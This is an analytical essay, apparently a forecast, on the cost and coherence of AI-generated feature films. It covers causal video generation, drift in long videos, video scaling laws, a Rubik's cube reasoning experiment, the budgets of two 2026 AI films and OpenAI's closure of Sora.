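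Yin's CausVid and a successor called Self Forcing both started from the small Wan 2.1. Mao and colleagues list measurements for all three on one H100, at 832 by 480 pixels:

| Model | Frames per second | Wait for the first frame | Match with prompt | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, whole clip at once | 0.78 | 103 s | 80.1 | 84.3 |
| CausVid | 17.0 | 0.69 s | 69.8 | 81.2 |
| Self Forcing | 17.0 | 0.69 s | 81.3 | 84.3 |

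These videos play at 16 frames a second, so the causal models generate them slightly faster than real time. The 22-fold speed-up comes at least partly from running the network fewer times. Self Forcing is a four-step model, according to *Head Forcing* (2026), and going from 100 runs to four would by itself allow a 25-fold speed-up. In a five-second clip, causal generation mainly shortens the wait. It saves more computation in longer videos.

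Mao and colleagues report that LongLive, a related model that attends to the most recent frames and a few from the beginning, generates 30-second videos at 20.7 frames a second. It also scored higher than Self Forcing on a version of VBench for long videos, 83.5 to 81.6. At 20.7 frames a second, one H100 could generate 100 minutes of footage in 77 minutes, for about $4 at the rent assumed earlier. The footage would be silent and low in resolution, and there is little reason to think it would stay coherent for that long.

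LongLive is fast partly because it discards most of what it has generated from memory. Several teams are trying to store more in less memory. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the growing store of keys and values in 24 of its model's 32 layers with a fixed-size memory, which the network updates as it reads each token. The other eight layers keep a compressed store, so the model can still look up earlier details. An 80-gigabyte A100 could handle videos 1.68 times longer than with ordinary attention in those 24 layers, and the model ran 2.14 times faster at 255,000 tokens.

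Ge and colleagues trained Chimera on five-second clips and then had it generate 30-second videos. In the last five seconds, a standard measure of how realistic the frames look was 6.5% worse, compared with more than 50% for older designs. The measure is based on separate frames, so it doesn't show whether a character's face stays the same.

Developers can also keep an ordinary cache but be more selective about what goes into it. *Focused Forcing* (2026) keeps only the most useful old frames, which made Self Forcing 1.45 times faster and raised its visual quality score from 76.6 to 80.0. Some old frames had apparently been making the video worse. But a model can also discard too much. In tests of videos longer than two minutes, *Ms. Forcing* (2026) reports more drift in methods that keep less of the distant past.

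### Why long videos drift

A causal model ordinarily learns to continue real footage, but in use it has to continue its own, which contains small errors, as *AlayaWorld* (2026) explains. The model hasn't learned to correct them, so it continues from a slightly wrong face or colour and adds new errors. According to *ABot-World-0* (2026), the picture gets worse, people change identity, and movement slows or stops. *Goodbye Drift* (2026) adds that errors also build up in the cache, where they degrade colour, contrast and texture until the program resets it. *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation* (2026) found the same problem in Kling, a commercial model, whose long videos were too sharp and had oversaturated colours.

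A toy model shows how much depends on the share of the error that carries over from one piece to the next. Let $e_k$ be the error after piece $k$, $b$ the new error in each piece and $a$ the share of the old error that carries over:

$$e_{k+1} = a\,e_k + b$$

Suppose each piece lasts five seconds and adds an error of 0.1%. If all of the old error carries over ($a = 1$), the total error is 4.8% after four minutes and 120% after 100 minutes. If 99% carries over, the total is 3.8% after four minutes and never rises above 10%. Models with these two rates would look similar after four minutes, but only the second could make a film. Real drift is more complicated, but the example shows why good results on short tests are weak evidence of how a model will perform at feature length.

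Training a model on its own output should lower $a$. During training, Self Forcing generates a whole clip, conditioning each piece on the pieces it has just made, and learns from how the clip differs from realistic video. Its errors therefore appear while training can still adjust the model to keep them from growing. This probably helps explain why Self Forcing matches prompts so much better than CausVid in the table above. However, *ABot-World-0* notes that video still drifts over long stretches even with this kind of training, because attending to the full history takes too much computation.

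Another approach avoids the long chain of pieces. A program can generate widely spaced frames first and then fill the gaps, so that each stretch has to fit a fixed frame at both ends. This could work for a film with a finished script, but it can't work for programs that respond to a user in real time, because what comes next depends on the user.

*Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) and *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) each used 128 prompts to measure the quality of videos made with these methods. The videos lasted about four minutes, which is 4% of a 100-minute film. Longer tests may exist, and longer demonstrations do, but a demonstration can be the best of many attempts. Both papers scored these long videos only on qualities such as sharpness, smooth motion and whether the subject still looks the same, not on whether the events in the prompt took place, so a video of someone walking down the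 same street for four minutes could score well.

### Interactive worlds

Interactive world models, the most impressive use of causal generation, generate video in real time as a user moves around in it. Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that its Genie 3 ran at 720p and 24 frames a second, stayed largely consistent for a few minutes, and could retain details that had been out of view for up to about a minute. These are the developer's own claims and are more than a year old. *ABot-World-0* describes a world model that runs on a single desktop graphics card and can generate video indefinitely, though this doesn't mean the video stays consistent.

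World models show that generating many minutes of video in real time no longer requires a data centre. Their task is harder than making a film because they can't plan ahead or reject a bad take, but easier because they don't need a plot or characters who look the same when they return an hour later. A minute of memory is enough for many single scenes, but a film would need some other way to keep people and places consistent between scenes.

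### How fast do methods improve?

The best-known estimates are for language models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. In December 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI put the factor at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. For the earlier example of a film that costs 32 times too much, a factor of 3 a year would close the gap in a little over three years, and a factor of 6 in under two. A factor of 50 would close it in less than a year, while a factor of 1 would mean no improvement, so the gap would never close. Even the rate for language models is so uncertain that it is a weak basis for predicting when the gap will close.

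Estimating a comparable rate for video would require running the same quality test on many models released over several years, which none of the video papers above does. The closest is a comparison by Ge and colleagues, whose system, Chimera, needed 7.3 times less training compute than a version of Wan 2.1 to reach the same training error. Wan's developers published their design in March 2025 and Chimera followed in July 2026, so the compute required fell by a factor of about 4.4 a year. This rate falls between the two language-model estimates, but it rests on only two models, and Ge and colleagues chose the baseline themselves. It also measures training compute, while most of the savings in this section are in inference compute.

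A rate of improvement calculated from only two points can be misleading. TurboDiffusion came out nine months after the Wan design and was 199 times faster, which by the same calculation is more than 1,000-fold a year. That rate is unlikely to continue, because there is a limit to how far the number of network runs can be cut. Going from 100 runs to 4 saves a factor of 25, but going from 4 to 1, the minimum, would save at most another factor of 4.

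The other methods have limits too. In the SpargeAttention2 test, faster attention could save at most a factor of 6.2. An 8-bit number can shrink to 4 bits or fewer, but Mao and colleagues note that an image model with fewer than two bits per parameter can lose fine detail. Compression has no obvious lower limit, but fewer tokens leave less room for detail. Once the main network needs little time, other parts become the bottleneck. *FastVR* (2026), on restoring low-quality video, reports that the compressor and attention cause most of the delay in one-step models.

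Future gains will therefore have to come increasingly from new ideas. Researchers have found many in the past two years, but forecasters can't use the size of past gains to predict when the next ideas will come.

### Do better methods matter more than better chips?

Optimists say that a hardware slowdown would hardly matter, because methods improve much faster than chips. Recent results for video support them. No chip came close to becoming 100 times faster in the nine months before TurboDiffusion, and the newer Nvidia chip in Chung and colleagues' comparison typically used only 4% less energy.

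Some gains from better methods depend on the chip, though. Using 8-bit numbers saves time only on chips with fast circuits for them, which may be one reason TurboDiffusion gained more on the newer RTX 5090 than on the H100. A forecaster who counts this gain under algorithmic efficiency shouldn't count it again under price-performance.

Sceptics usually reply to the optimists that developers will use the savings to make longer and sharper video. Clips in 2026 are already longer and sharper, and Chen and colleagues describe a shift towards video with synchronised sound, editing and quick responses. With HunyuanVideo's design, making a film in 30-second passes at 1080p takes 20 times as much computation as making it in five-second passes at 720p. In native 4K it takes about 310 times as much, which would cancel all or most of TurboDiffusion's saving, depending on how much more computation sparse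 attention saves on longer clips.

Whether this delays AI films depends on what people expect from them. The $100 film in the question doesn't need 4K or long shots, so a developer could use all the savings to lower the price. Viewers may expect a sharper picture each year from a film "comparable to a big-budget studio film", but a large company could already pay for the computation. The savings matter most for personal films on demand, where a competitor offering longer and sharper video could easily push the computation per film back up.

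## Does more training compute make long video coherent, or only better-looking?

Cheaper methods let a developer generate more footage for the same money, but they don't make a model keep a face, a broken window or a quarrel consistent over 100 minutes. Many optimists expect more training compute to bring that ability, partly because scaling laws show that video models improve predictably with compute. But researchers have measured these laws on short clips.

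### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of many small training runs, so that they can estimate how a larger run would turn out. A common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the model's average error, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens it sees in training. For a video generator, the error is the squared difference between the velocity the network predicts and the true one. $E$ is the error that remains however much the model is trained, because part of what it has to predict is random. The exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as $N$ and $D$ grow. If $a$ is 0.33, for example, using ten times as many parameters reduces the second term to a little under half its size.

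Training takes roughly $6ND$ FLOP, three times as much as running the finished model on the same tokens. With a fixed budget $C$, the developer therefore has to choose between a larger model and more training data. If the developer chooses the best split, the error above the floor falls in proportion to

$$C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

### The laws measured for video

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), a team from Kuaishou and two Chinese universities, published an early scaling law for video in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*. They fitted their curve to small models and then tested it on two larger ones. One used almost 100 times as much compute as the biggest runs in their search for the best model size, and its error was within 0.15% of the prediction.

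The predictions were this good only when the team chose, separately for each model, how far to adjust the parameters at each update and how many examples to use for it. With these two settings fixed, the law overestimated the best model size. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the law based on separately chosen settings gave a model with 39.9% fewer parameters and a similar error. A smaller model takes less computation per second of footage, which matters for the price of films.

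Two other teams fitted laws to larger models:

| Study | Footage | Model sizes in the fit | Training compute | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | low resolution | 17 to 260 million parameters | $3\times10^{17}$ to $6\times10^{18}$ FLOP | $C^{0.41}$ |
| *HunyuanVideo* | first, low-resolution training stage | 92 million to 6.6 billion | shown only in a graph | $C^{0.36}$ |
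| Ge and colleagues | five-second clips at 180p | about 55 million to 4 billion in use per token | $1.8\times10^{17}$ to $9.5\times10^{20}$ FLOP | $C^{0.54}$ to $C^{0.56}$ |

The scaling laws differ on how to split extra compute between model size and training data. Under the law in *HunyuanVideo*, 1,000 times as much compute should go to a model 12 times larger and 77 times as many training tokens. Under the law from Ge and colleagues, it should go to a model about 46 times larger and 21 times as many tokens. One possible reason is that the Hunyuan team started its video runs from models already trained on images, while Ge and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Ge and colleagues' exponent is also uncertain, with an 80% interval of 0.47 to 0.80 for one of their three estimates.

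If coherence needs 1,000 times as much training compute, the resulting model could easily cost 12 to 46 times as much to run per token. Better training would therefore raise the cost of generating a film as well as the chance that it is good.

Under the scaling law in *HunyuanVideo*, the best model size for about $7\times10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute is 13 billion parameters, with some 920 billion training tokens. That compute is less than 1% of the estimated total for training GPT-4. The HunyuanVideo figure covers only the first stage of video training, and the team also considered the compute needed to generate video when it chose the model size.

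Progress along these curves is slow. With the exponents from Ge and colleagues, halving the error above the floor takes about 47 times as much compute. With those from Yin and colleagues, it takes about 95 times as much. Ge and colleagues' fitted curve is

$$L = 0.124 + 8.07\,N^{-0.330} + 145.2\,D^{-0.394}$$

At $10^{21}$ FLOP, about the size of the paper's largest video run, the best possible split of compute gives an error of 0.138, of which 0.124 is a floor that more compute can't lower. At GPT-4's estimated $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, the same curve gives 0.126. So 20,000 times as much compute would lower the average error by only about 8%. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but it shows how little further the measured error can fall. Whatever training compute can contribute to turning a 180p test model into one fit for cinema would have to come within that 8% reduction.

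The same kind of curve appears in narrower footage. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters on 2.5-second clips from car cameras, in more than 200 runs. Longer training quickly brought each model close to its error floor (average exponent 0.74), and larger models had lower floors. The team then trained a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit, and its error came within 3.6% of the prediction.

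### Why a lower error may not mean a coherent film

The error in these laws is an average over every number in a compressed clip. If a character's scar moves from the left cheek to the right, few of those numbers change. Leaves moving in the background can change far more of them, though hardly any viewer would notice if the model got the leaves wrong.

The short length of training clips is a worse problem. For example, a character might pocket a key in the third scene of a film and need it in the fortieth. No five-second clip contains both scenes, so a model's error on these clips doesn't depend on whether it can keep track of the key. A scaling law fitted to such clips therefore can't show whether more compute fixes these mistakes, even if it predicts the error accurately.

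Even in a video a few seconds long, lower error can come with worse mistakes. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with videos of a 2×2 Rubik's Cube. Given a first image of the solved cube and a list of nine turns, the model has to generate about 3.3 seconds of video showing those turns. The camera shows only three of the six faces, so coloured stickers disappear from view and come back elsewhere. A simulator gives the right answer for every sticker.

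Every film has this problem on a larger scale. When something leaves the picture and later returns, the model has to infer what happened to it in between.

The team trained models of seven sizes, from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos each. After 1.5 million videos, the largest causal model had a lower average error than the 70-million-parameter model. But it got all the visible stickers correct after 3.67% of turns, compared with 41% for the smaller model.

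With more training, the large model overtook the small one. It was correct after 0.3% of turns when trained with about $9\times10^{18}$ FLOP, and after 83.7% when trained with $2.7\times10^{20}$ FLOP. A forecaster who tested it only at the lower level of compute would have concluded that it couldn't do the task.

The pictures looked convincing long before they were correct. In one example from a model with 270 million parameters, the cube had the right shape after $3\times10^{18}$ FLOP of training, but the 12 visible stickers were not all correct until 17 times as much compute had been used. In a separate test, an earlier causal model had learned to turn the cube but not how the turns changed the colours. It made the ninth turn correctly in 80.6% of videos, but the stickers after that turn were correct in only 0.3%.

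### What would 98% accuracy take?

Guo and colleagues also extended their trends to 98% accuracy. They took the best result at each level of compute, $C$, and fitted a power law to the share of failures, $1-a = A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $a$ is the accuracy. They fitted the middle third and the final third of the results separately. The costs in the table use their assumption that an H100 runs at half its peak speed, and the $3 hourly rent from the earlier examples.

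| Model and task | Part of the results used | Training compute for 98% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, average over single turns | final third | $2.0\times10^{21}$ FLOP | $3,400 |
| Causal, average over single turns | middle third | $3.7\times10^{25}$ FLOP | $62 million |
| Causal, all nine turns in a video | final third | $2.2\times10^{22}$ FLOP | $36,000 |
| Causal, all nine turns in a video | middle third | $1.2\times10^{34}$ FLOP | beyond any budget |
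| Whole clip at once, average over single turns | final third | $1.9\times10^{34}$ FLOP | beyond any budget |
| Whole clip at once, average over single turns | middle third | $1.9\times10^{27}$ FLOP | $3.2 billion |

For single turns, the two estimates of the training compute the causal model needs to reach 98% differ by a factor of 18,000, depending on which data points are used. The lower amount would cost less than a used car, and the higher is almost twice GPT-4's training compute. The team warns that these figures "are not validated predictions", and they shouldn't be used in a forecast. The fits for whole videos rest on only six points each, and the test set has 100 videos, so 98% would mean two failures.

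For the causal model, the later results improve much faster than the middle ones, which supports the optimists' view. For the model that generates the whole clip at once, the later results improve more slowly, and the model never got all nine turns right in any test video. More compute helped the causal model a great deal but the other model very little, so a forecast based on compute alone would miss the effect of model design.

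The gap between single turns and whole videos also matters for films. If a model makes a film in 200 segments of 30 seconds and each has a 99% chance of fitting what came before, the chance that all 200 fit is 13%. At 90%, it is less than one in a billion. Retakes can fix this with little extra computing, since a segment with a 90% chance needs only 1.1 attempts on average. But the program has to detect the mistake first, and it can't detect a mistake about the key from scene three by checking the new segment alone.

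The usual tests of video models give little information about such mistakes. A high VBench score, even on the version for long videos, doesn't show whether a model can follow a plot. According to Guo and colleagues, VideoPhy and WorldModelBench test physical common sense, while the newer MBench and MemoBench focus on memory and changing surroundings.

### The case that coherence comes with scale

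OpenAI made the best-known case for scale in February 2024, with its first Sora model. Its *Video generation models as world simulators* compares samples made from the same starting noise at three stages of training: a base amount of compute, four times as much and 32 times as much. OpenAI concluded that quality "improves markedly as training compute increases".

OpenAI said in *Sora 2 is here* that object permanence had "emerged" from more training compute, without being programmed in. Object permanence, a simple kind of coherence, means that things continue to exist while they are out of sight. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is the GPT-1 of video* reports that OpenAI expected scaling up its models to produce further abilities in the same way.

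A comparison of samples is weak evidence about films, though. The developer chose the examples and published no coherence score alongside them, and a few seconds of video can't contain a plot. A 32-fold increase in compute is also small compared with what training might need. It would remove a little under half of the error above the floor, according to the law from Ge and colleagues.

The cube experiment gives the optimists better evidence, because the task is exact and its answers can be measured. The model with 1 billion parameters went from almost complete failure to 83.7% with about 30 times as much compute. If coherence over whole scenes behaves like this, it could arrive quite suddenly, and today's failures would be poor evidence that it won't. The date would then depend heavily on how large training runs can get.

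### The case for memory

Sceptics reply that scaling uses a lot of compute to learn something that could be written into a program. The cube experiment supports them too. Guo and colleagues gave the same puzzle to tiny networks that handled lists of sticker colours instead of video. One with about 2.8 million parameters, trained with about $3.5\times10^{16}$ FLOP, got the visible stickers right after 20 turns in 99.86% of tests. The largest causal video model used almost 8,000 times as much training compute and was less accurate even after fewer turns. This suggests that the rules of the cube are easy to learn and that most of the difficulty comes from tracking the cube through video.

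The team then combined the two approaches by training a video model with 20 million parameters to also predict the sticker colours and to use its own predictions while generating. Accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. A plain video model needed 550 million parameters and 30 times as much training compute to do equally well.

In a film, the equivalent of the sticker list might be a continuity sheet like the ones crews keep, recording each character's clothes, injuries and belongings in every scene. A language model could write and update it. But the team notes that its list of colours was handmade for one puzzle and may not carry over to other cases. A cube has 24 stickers and exact rules, whereas nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in a story.

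A further test helps separate memory from drift. When the team showed all six faces, so that nothing was hidden, a causal model with 270 million parameters improved from 34.67% to 93.44%. Showing every face also changed the picture the model had to generate, so memory may not explain the whole gain.

In the other test, the largest model was given real footage of everything before each turn, instead of the video it had generated. This raised its accuracy after the ninth turn from 10% to 45%. Drift therefore explains a good part of the failures, but the model was still wrong more than half the time, so methods that only stop errors from building up wouldn't have solved the problem.

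### Where would long training videos come from?

Long video may also be incoherent because models are trained on hardly any of it. According to *HunyuanVideo*, the Hunyuan team used software to cut its raw videos into single shots. The team also removed near-duplicates and filtered out blurred, slow or text-heavy clips. People then picked about a million clips for the last stage of training, judging them on qualities such as colour, lighting and motion.

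A model wrote the captions, which cover the main content, background, style, type of shot, lighting and atmosphere. Another program added labels for any of 14 camera movements, and some captions also describe scene transitions. But a clip of about five seconds can't show that a character is angry because of something that happened an hour earlier, so its caption is unlikely to mention it.

Models can generate videos somewhat longer than their training clips. Chimera went from five-second training clips to 30-second videos, which Ge and colleagues attribute partly to leaving out the usual numerical labels for each token's position. In a longer video, those labels take combinations of values that did not occur in training. Some failures on long video may therefore come from a model's design rather than a lack of long training examples. However, keeping the picture stable for 30 seconds is a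 different ability from keeping a film's fortieth scene consistent with its third.

Long examples are scarce partly because a given amount of footage contains fewer long examples than short ones. Besnier and colleagues got about 6.3 million training clips from the 5,500 hours of video in their driving study. The same amount of cinema would be only 3,300 films of 100 minutes each.

Repeating the same footage could make up for some of this. When Besnier and colleagues cut the footage available to a model with 135 million parameters from 5,500 hours to 55, and showed it the same clips up to 200 times, the error rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980. With 5.5 hours and close to 2,000 repetitions, it rose sharply. They suggest that repetition does little harm because training adds new noise to a clip each time. However, they expect larger models to need more new footage, and stories vary in more ways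 than driving footage does.

Training on whole films would also take a lot of compute, but far less at low resolution. The earlier estimate of $3.7\times10^{25}$ FLOP for one pass through 1,000 films was for 720p. At 320 by 180 pixels, each film has a sixteenth as many tokens, so attention takes 1/256 as much computation and the total falls to about $1.4\times10^{23}$ FLOP. At the rental prices and efficiencies used earlier, that would cost $270,000 to $450,000. One pass through 100,000 films at this resolution would take less compute than training GPT-4 did.

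A developer could therefore train one model on whole films at low resolution to learn how they unfold, and leave the detail to another model trained on short clips. Hardware would not be the main obstacle. The developer would still need the films, along with descriptions that connect one scene to the next. It's also unproven that a model would learn plot and motive from low-resolution video.

### A novel costs less than a second of video

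A film also needs someone or something to plan it. Novels are a good test of whether computation limits planning, because they need characters, causes and a plot over hundreds of pages, but no pictures.

English text takes about four tokens for every three words, so a 100,000-word novel has roughly 133,000 tokens. Take a language model with 100 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 10,240, which are invented but realistic dimensions. Each new token attends only to earlier ones, which halves the cost of attention:

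$$2Nn = 2 \times 10^{11} \times 133{,}000 \approx 2.7\times10^{16}$$

$$2Ldn^2 = 2 \times 80 \times 10{,}240 \times 133{,}000^2 \approx 2.9\times10^{16}$$

The whole novel takes about $5.6\times10^{16}$ FLOP. HunyuanVideo's original method takes about $1.35\times10^{17}$ FLOP for one second of 720p video, so the novel uses as much computation as about 0.4 seconds of footage. The 100-minute film made from five-second clips takes $8.1\times10^{20}$ FLOP, as much computation as about 14,500 novels.

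The newest video methods narrow the gap. If they reduce the computation for video by a factor of 75 to 100, writing the novel takes as much computation as generating 31 to 41 seconds of footage, still less than 1% of the film. The difference in price is probably smaller than the difference in FLOP, because language models generate one token at a time, which uses chips less efficiently. Outlines, revisions and hidden reasoning would add computation, but even 100 complete drafts take less than a minute of video made with the original method.

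Any weakness in AI-written novels is hard to blame on a shortage of inference compute, because a company could generate a million novels for less than a tenth of the computation HunyuanVideo would need to make one film in a single pass. If none of them were worth reading, faster chips would not fix that, and if some were good, the company would still need a reliable way to find them.

A slowdown in chip progress could still delay good novels and scripts, because a better language model may need a much larger training run. A forecast that counts only the cost of generating video would leave out this delay, because it would come from training language models.

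If AI can already write a coherent novel, planning is less of an obstacle for films, and the remaining difficulty is the footage. The hobbyist on LessWrong had trouble with both, but that was one person's attempt, and a company could build a better system around the same models. Even if a good script specifies that a woman comes back in a torn coat, the video model still has to draw the same tear in the same sleeve.

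## What do AI-generated films cost today, and who gets the chips?

People can already keep details consistent between shots, such as a tear in a sleeve, by generating each shot repeatedly and keeping the take that fits. Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells tools for AI video, made two feature-length films this way in 2026. Their budgets are useful evidence of what an AI film costs, but nearly all the figures come from Higgsfield, which made both films to advertise its product.

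### The two films

The 95-minute action fantasy *Hell Grind* took two weeks and $500,000 to make, with 80% of the money spent on compute, according to *This Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make. $400,000 Was AI Compute Costs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. For the first 25 minutes, the team generated 16,181 clips and kept 253 shots, or about 64 clips for each shot kept. Higgsfield showed the film in Cannes in May, but not as part of the official festival, according to The A.V. Club's *AI movie hallucinates "Cannes" debut*.

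The main model behind *Hell Grind* was very probably ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Higgsfield's press release, printed in The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, names it along with two of Higgsfield's own models, Soul Cinema and Soul Cast. Dr. Web's *KI-Film Hell Grind* names Google's Veo 3 instead, but the Wall Street Journal only gives Veo 3 as an example of the tools Higgsfield relies on in general. Each prompt produced about 15 seconds of footage, which is the longest clip Seedance 2.0 makes, while Veo 3 stops at eight seconds. The team may have used other models for some shots, since Higgsfield's platform offers models from several developers, including Veo 3, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*.

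*The Cully Hill Boys*, a 110-minute action comedy about London rappers, followed in August. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) reports that it was made in four weeks for $2 million, and that half the money went on AI tokens, the units AI companies bill by. ASCII.jp's *実在キャストをAIで再現、110分の長編映画が公開 製作費は約3.15億円、半分がAI生成コスト* (2026) also puts the compute at about $1 million and says that the team of 28 used Seedance 2.5, among other tools. Daily Maverick (2026) says almost the whole budget went on compute, but the $1 million figure is better supported.

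Even with the lower figure, each finished minute of *The Cully Hill Boys* cost about $9,100 in compute, compared with $4,200 for *Hell Grind*. One reason may be the price of the newer model. Higgsfield's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* lists an eight-second clip from Seedance 2.5 at 1080p for $6.27 to $13.06, or 78 cents to $1.63 a second. If the team paid those prices for everything, $1 million would have bought 93 to 193 seconds of footage for each second in the film.

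### What people still did

People wrote both scripts. The makers of *Hell Grind* had developed theirs over several years, according to Screen Daily. Timothy Planagan had worked on *The Cully Hill Boys* for almost five years, according to CzechCrunch's *Umělá inteligence místo filmového štábu*.

For *Hell Grind*, 15 directors, cinematographers and editors turned the script into shots. Higgsfield's production diary, *World's First Ever 80 Minute AI Film*, describes several teams, each with its own director and a target of two and a half usable minutes a day. Their prompts averaged 3,000 words and specified the camera, lighting and style. The prompts also stated that objects have weight and that props shouldn't float. A Higgsfield program can expand a page of script into such a prompt, but the filmmakers still had to adjust the wording between attempts.

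*The Cully Hill Boys* had nine directors and needed even more preparation. The team made over 140 character cards, each specifying how a character looks and behaves, to keep the character consistent from shot to shot. The story is set in 2011, so the team had to write prompts that excluded modern phones and newer cars. Several celebrities licensed their faces and voices for leading roles, and they had to supply only photographs and two minutes of speech.

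People also chose which takes to use. Adil Alimzhanov, who worked on *Hell Grind*, told the Wall Street Journal that the team threw away hundreds of videos because the hero's eye twitched wrongly, his jaw wasn't clenched or the camera stopped too early. Scenes with several characters were the hardest. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen Daily that making them felt like playing "a slot machine", and that some shots took hundreds of attempts.

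So neither film would count as made "to a prompt" under Scott Alexander's 2028 question, and it's doubtful that either would be good enough to qualify. *The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) describes a flashback that briefly moved the reviewer, until the characters began laughing in eerie unison. *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* (Barlow, 2026) concludes that Hollywood can stop worrying for now. Semafor thought the writing was the best part of *The Cully Hill Boys*, but complained about over-polished images and a character who hardly reacts to a violent beating. Chuck Russell, who directed *The Mask*, found the characters in *Hell Grind* charming, but his new company is a partner of Higgsfield.

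### Reconstructing the bill for Hell Grind

A rough check on the reported $400,000 needs only three numbers:

$$\text{bill} = \text{price per second} \times \text{running time} \times \text{seconds generated per second kept}$$

The running time is 5,700 seconds. The last number is harder to work out, because the ratio of 64 is in clips rather than seconds. The 253 shots fill 25 minutes, so they last 5.9 seconds on average, and the editors cut them from clips of about 15 seconds. At that length, 16,181 clips add up to 67 hours of footage, or 162 seconds for each second kept. If the ratio was the same for the rest of the film, the team generated 256 hours in all.

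*The AI Movie ‘Hell Grind’ Made Me Feel Something Real* puts the total at only around 100 hours, or 64 seconds generated for each second kept. Either many clips were shorter than 15 seconds, or somebody multiplied the running time by the clip ratio. The table shows both figures.

The Seedance prices are for 720p video and come from *Seedance 2.0 Pricing in 2026* (2026), a comparison by Higgsfield, which itself sells the model. The Veo 3 price comes from Sacra's *Higgsfield Shifts Toward Price and Infrastructure*.

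| Model and seller | Price per second | Finished film only | 64 seconds per second kept | 162 seconds per second kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's Dreamina | 16 cents | $920 | $59,000 | $149,000 |
| Seedance 2.0, Higgsfield | 19 cents | $1,100 | $71,000 | $179,000 |
| Seedance 2.0, fal.ai | 30 cents | $1,730 | $111,000 | $280,000 |
| Seedance 2.0, Runway | 36 cents | $2,050 | $131,000 | $332,000 |
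| Veo 3, Runway | 40 cents | $2,280 | $146,000 | $369,000 |

KOCPC's *Behind the Scenes of Hell Grind, the First AI Feature Film* (2026) estimates that the clips for the first 25 minutes cost up to $69,000. At that rate, the clips for the whole film would cost about $262,000, within the range in the last column.

All of these totals are below $400,000. The difference could have several causes:

- The team may have generated some footage at 1080p or 4K, which costs more than 720p.
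- The remaining 70 minutes may have needed more attempts. At fal.ai's price, about 100 clips for each shot kept would be enough to bring the total to $400,000.
- The bill probably also includes character designs and other still images, which the count of video clips leaves out.
- Higgsfield may have valued the work at the retail price of its own credits.

The last explanation fits surprisingly well. The production diary gave a budget of 10 million credits. Higgsfield's largest listed plan costs $129 for 3,000 credits, so 10 million would cost a customer $430,000. But the diary was describing a plan for an 80-minute film, not a final account. Mashrabov also told the Wall Street Journal that renting from specialist cloud companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave had kept the bill down, which makes the bill sound more like money actually spent. At 720p, 10 million credits would also buy 2.4 times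 as much footage as even the higher estimate, so the team must have spent many of them on something else or had some left over.

None of these prices is the cost of the computation alone. Renting chips to generate 256 hours of footage in five-second clips would cost about $230,000 to $385,000 with the original HunyuanVideo method, but perhaps only $2,000 to $5,000 with the fastest methods. Either Seedance takes far more computation than an optimised open model, or a large part of its price is the sellers' margin. A forecaster who treats $400,000 as the hardware cost of a film could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

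### What better models could save without better chips

The team generated 64 clips for each shot it kept, so it discarded more than 98% of them. A model that produced usable clips more often would make the film cheaper even if chips never improved. The table uses the lowest Seedance price and the price at fal.ai, and assumes 15-second clips.

| Clips generated per shot kept | Bill at 16 cents a second | Bill at 30 cents a second |
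|---|---|---|
| 64 | $149,000 | $280,000 |
| 16 | $37,000 | $70,000 |
| 4 | $9,300 | $17,500 |
| 1 | $2,300 | $4,400 |
| 1, at exactly the length needed | $920 | $1,730 |

Going from 64 clips to 4 would cut costs by the same factor as four doublings of price-performance, which would take eight years if it doubles every two years. Avoiding all waste would be equivalent to seven doublings. This supports the view that hardware isn't the main obstacle, since much of the cost comes from the models' mistakes.

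The savings would probably be smaller in practice. Even with a perfect model, directors would reject some takes because they wanted a different performance. The number of takes also depends on how fussy the filmmakers are. The hobbyist on LessWrong generated only about eight times as much footage as ended up in the film. A better model may also cost more per second of footage.

Someone also has to watch the takes. For *Hell Grind*, 256 hours of footage would be about 17 hours of viewing for each of the 15 people if they split it evenly, which is manageable in two weeks. A system that makes films without human help would need another model to review the takes and detect flaws as small as a wrongly twitching eye.

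Even without any waste, the film would cost more than the 2030 market's $100 limit at every price in the first table. With the higher estimate of waste, it would cost about $65,000 even at Google's list price of 7 cents a second. That figure assumes Google's model could make *Hell Grind* with the same number of takes, which nobody has shown.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

A company with enough chips for video may still prefer to use them for something else. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, less than six months after launching it as an app with a feed of short AI videos. The company said it needed to focus as demand for compute grew, and that the Sora researchers would continue working on simulated worlds for training robots.

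Outsiders disagree about how much Sora cost to run. In November 2025, Forbes estimated about $15 million a day by multiplying an analyst's figure of $1.30 per ten-second clip by some 11 million clips a day. The cost per clip is plausible, at 13 cents a second, but the number of clips was a guess. After Sora closed, the Wall Street Journal put the cost at about $1 million a day. Both estimates could be roughly right for their time, because the app lost many of its users after the first wave of interest.

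If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $1 million a day pays for about 14,000 of them running around the clock, and $15 million a day pays for more than 200,000. Closing Sora would have freed a useful but modest number of chips at the lower figure and a very large number at the higher one. So the closure by itself is weak evidence that video generation was unaffordable.

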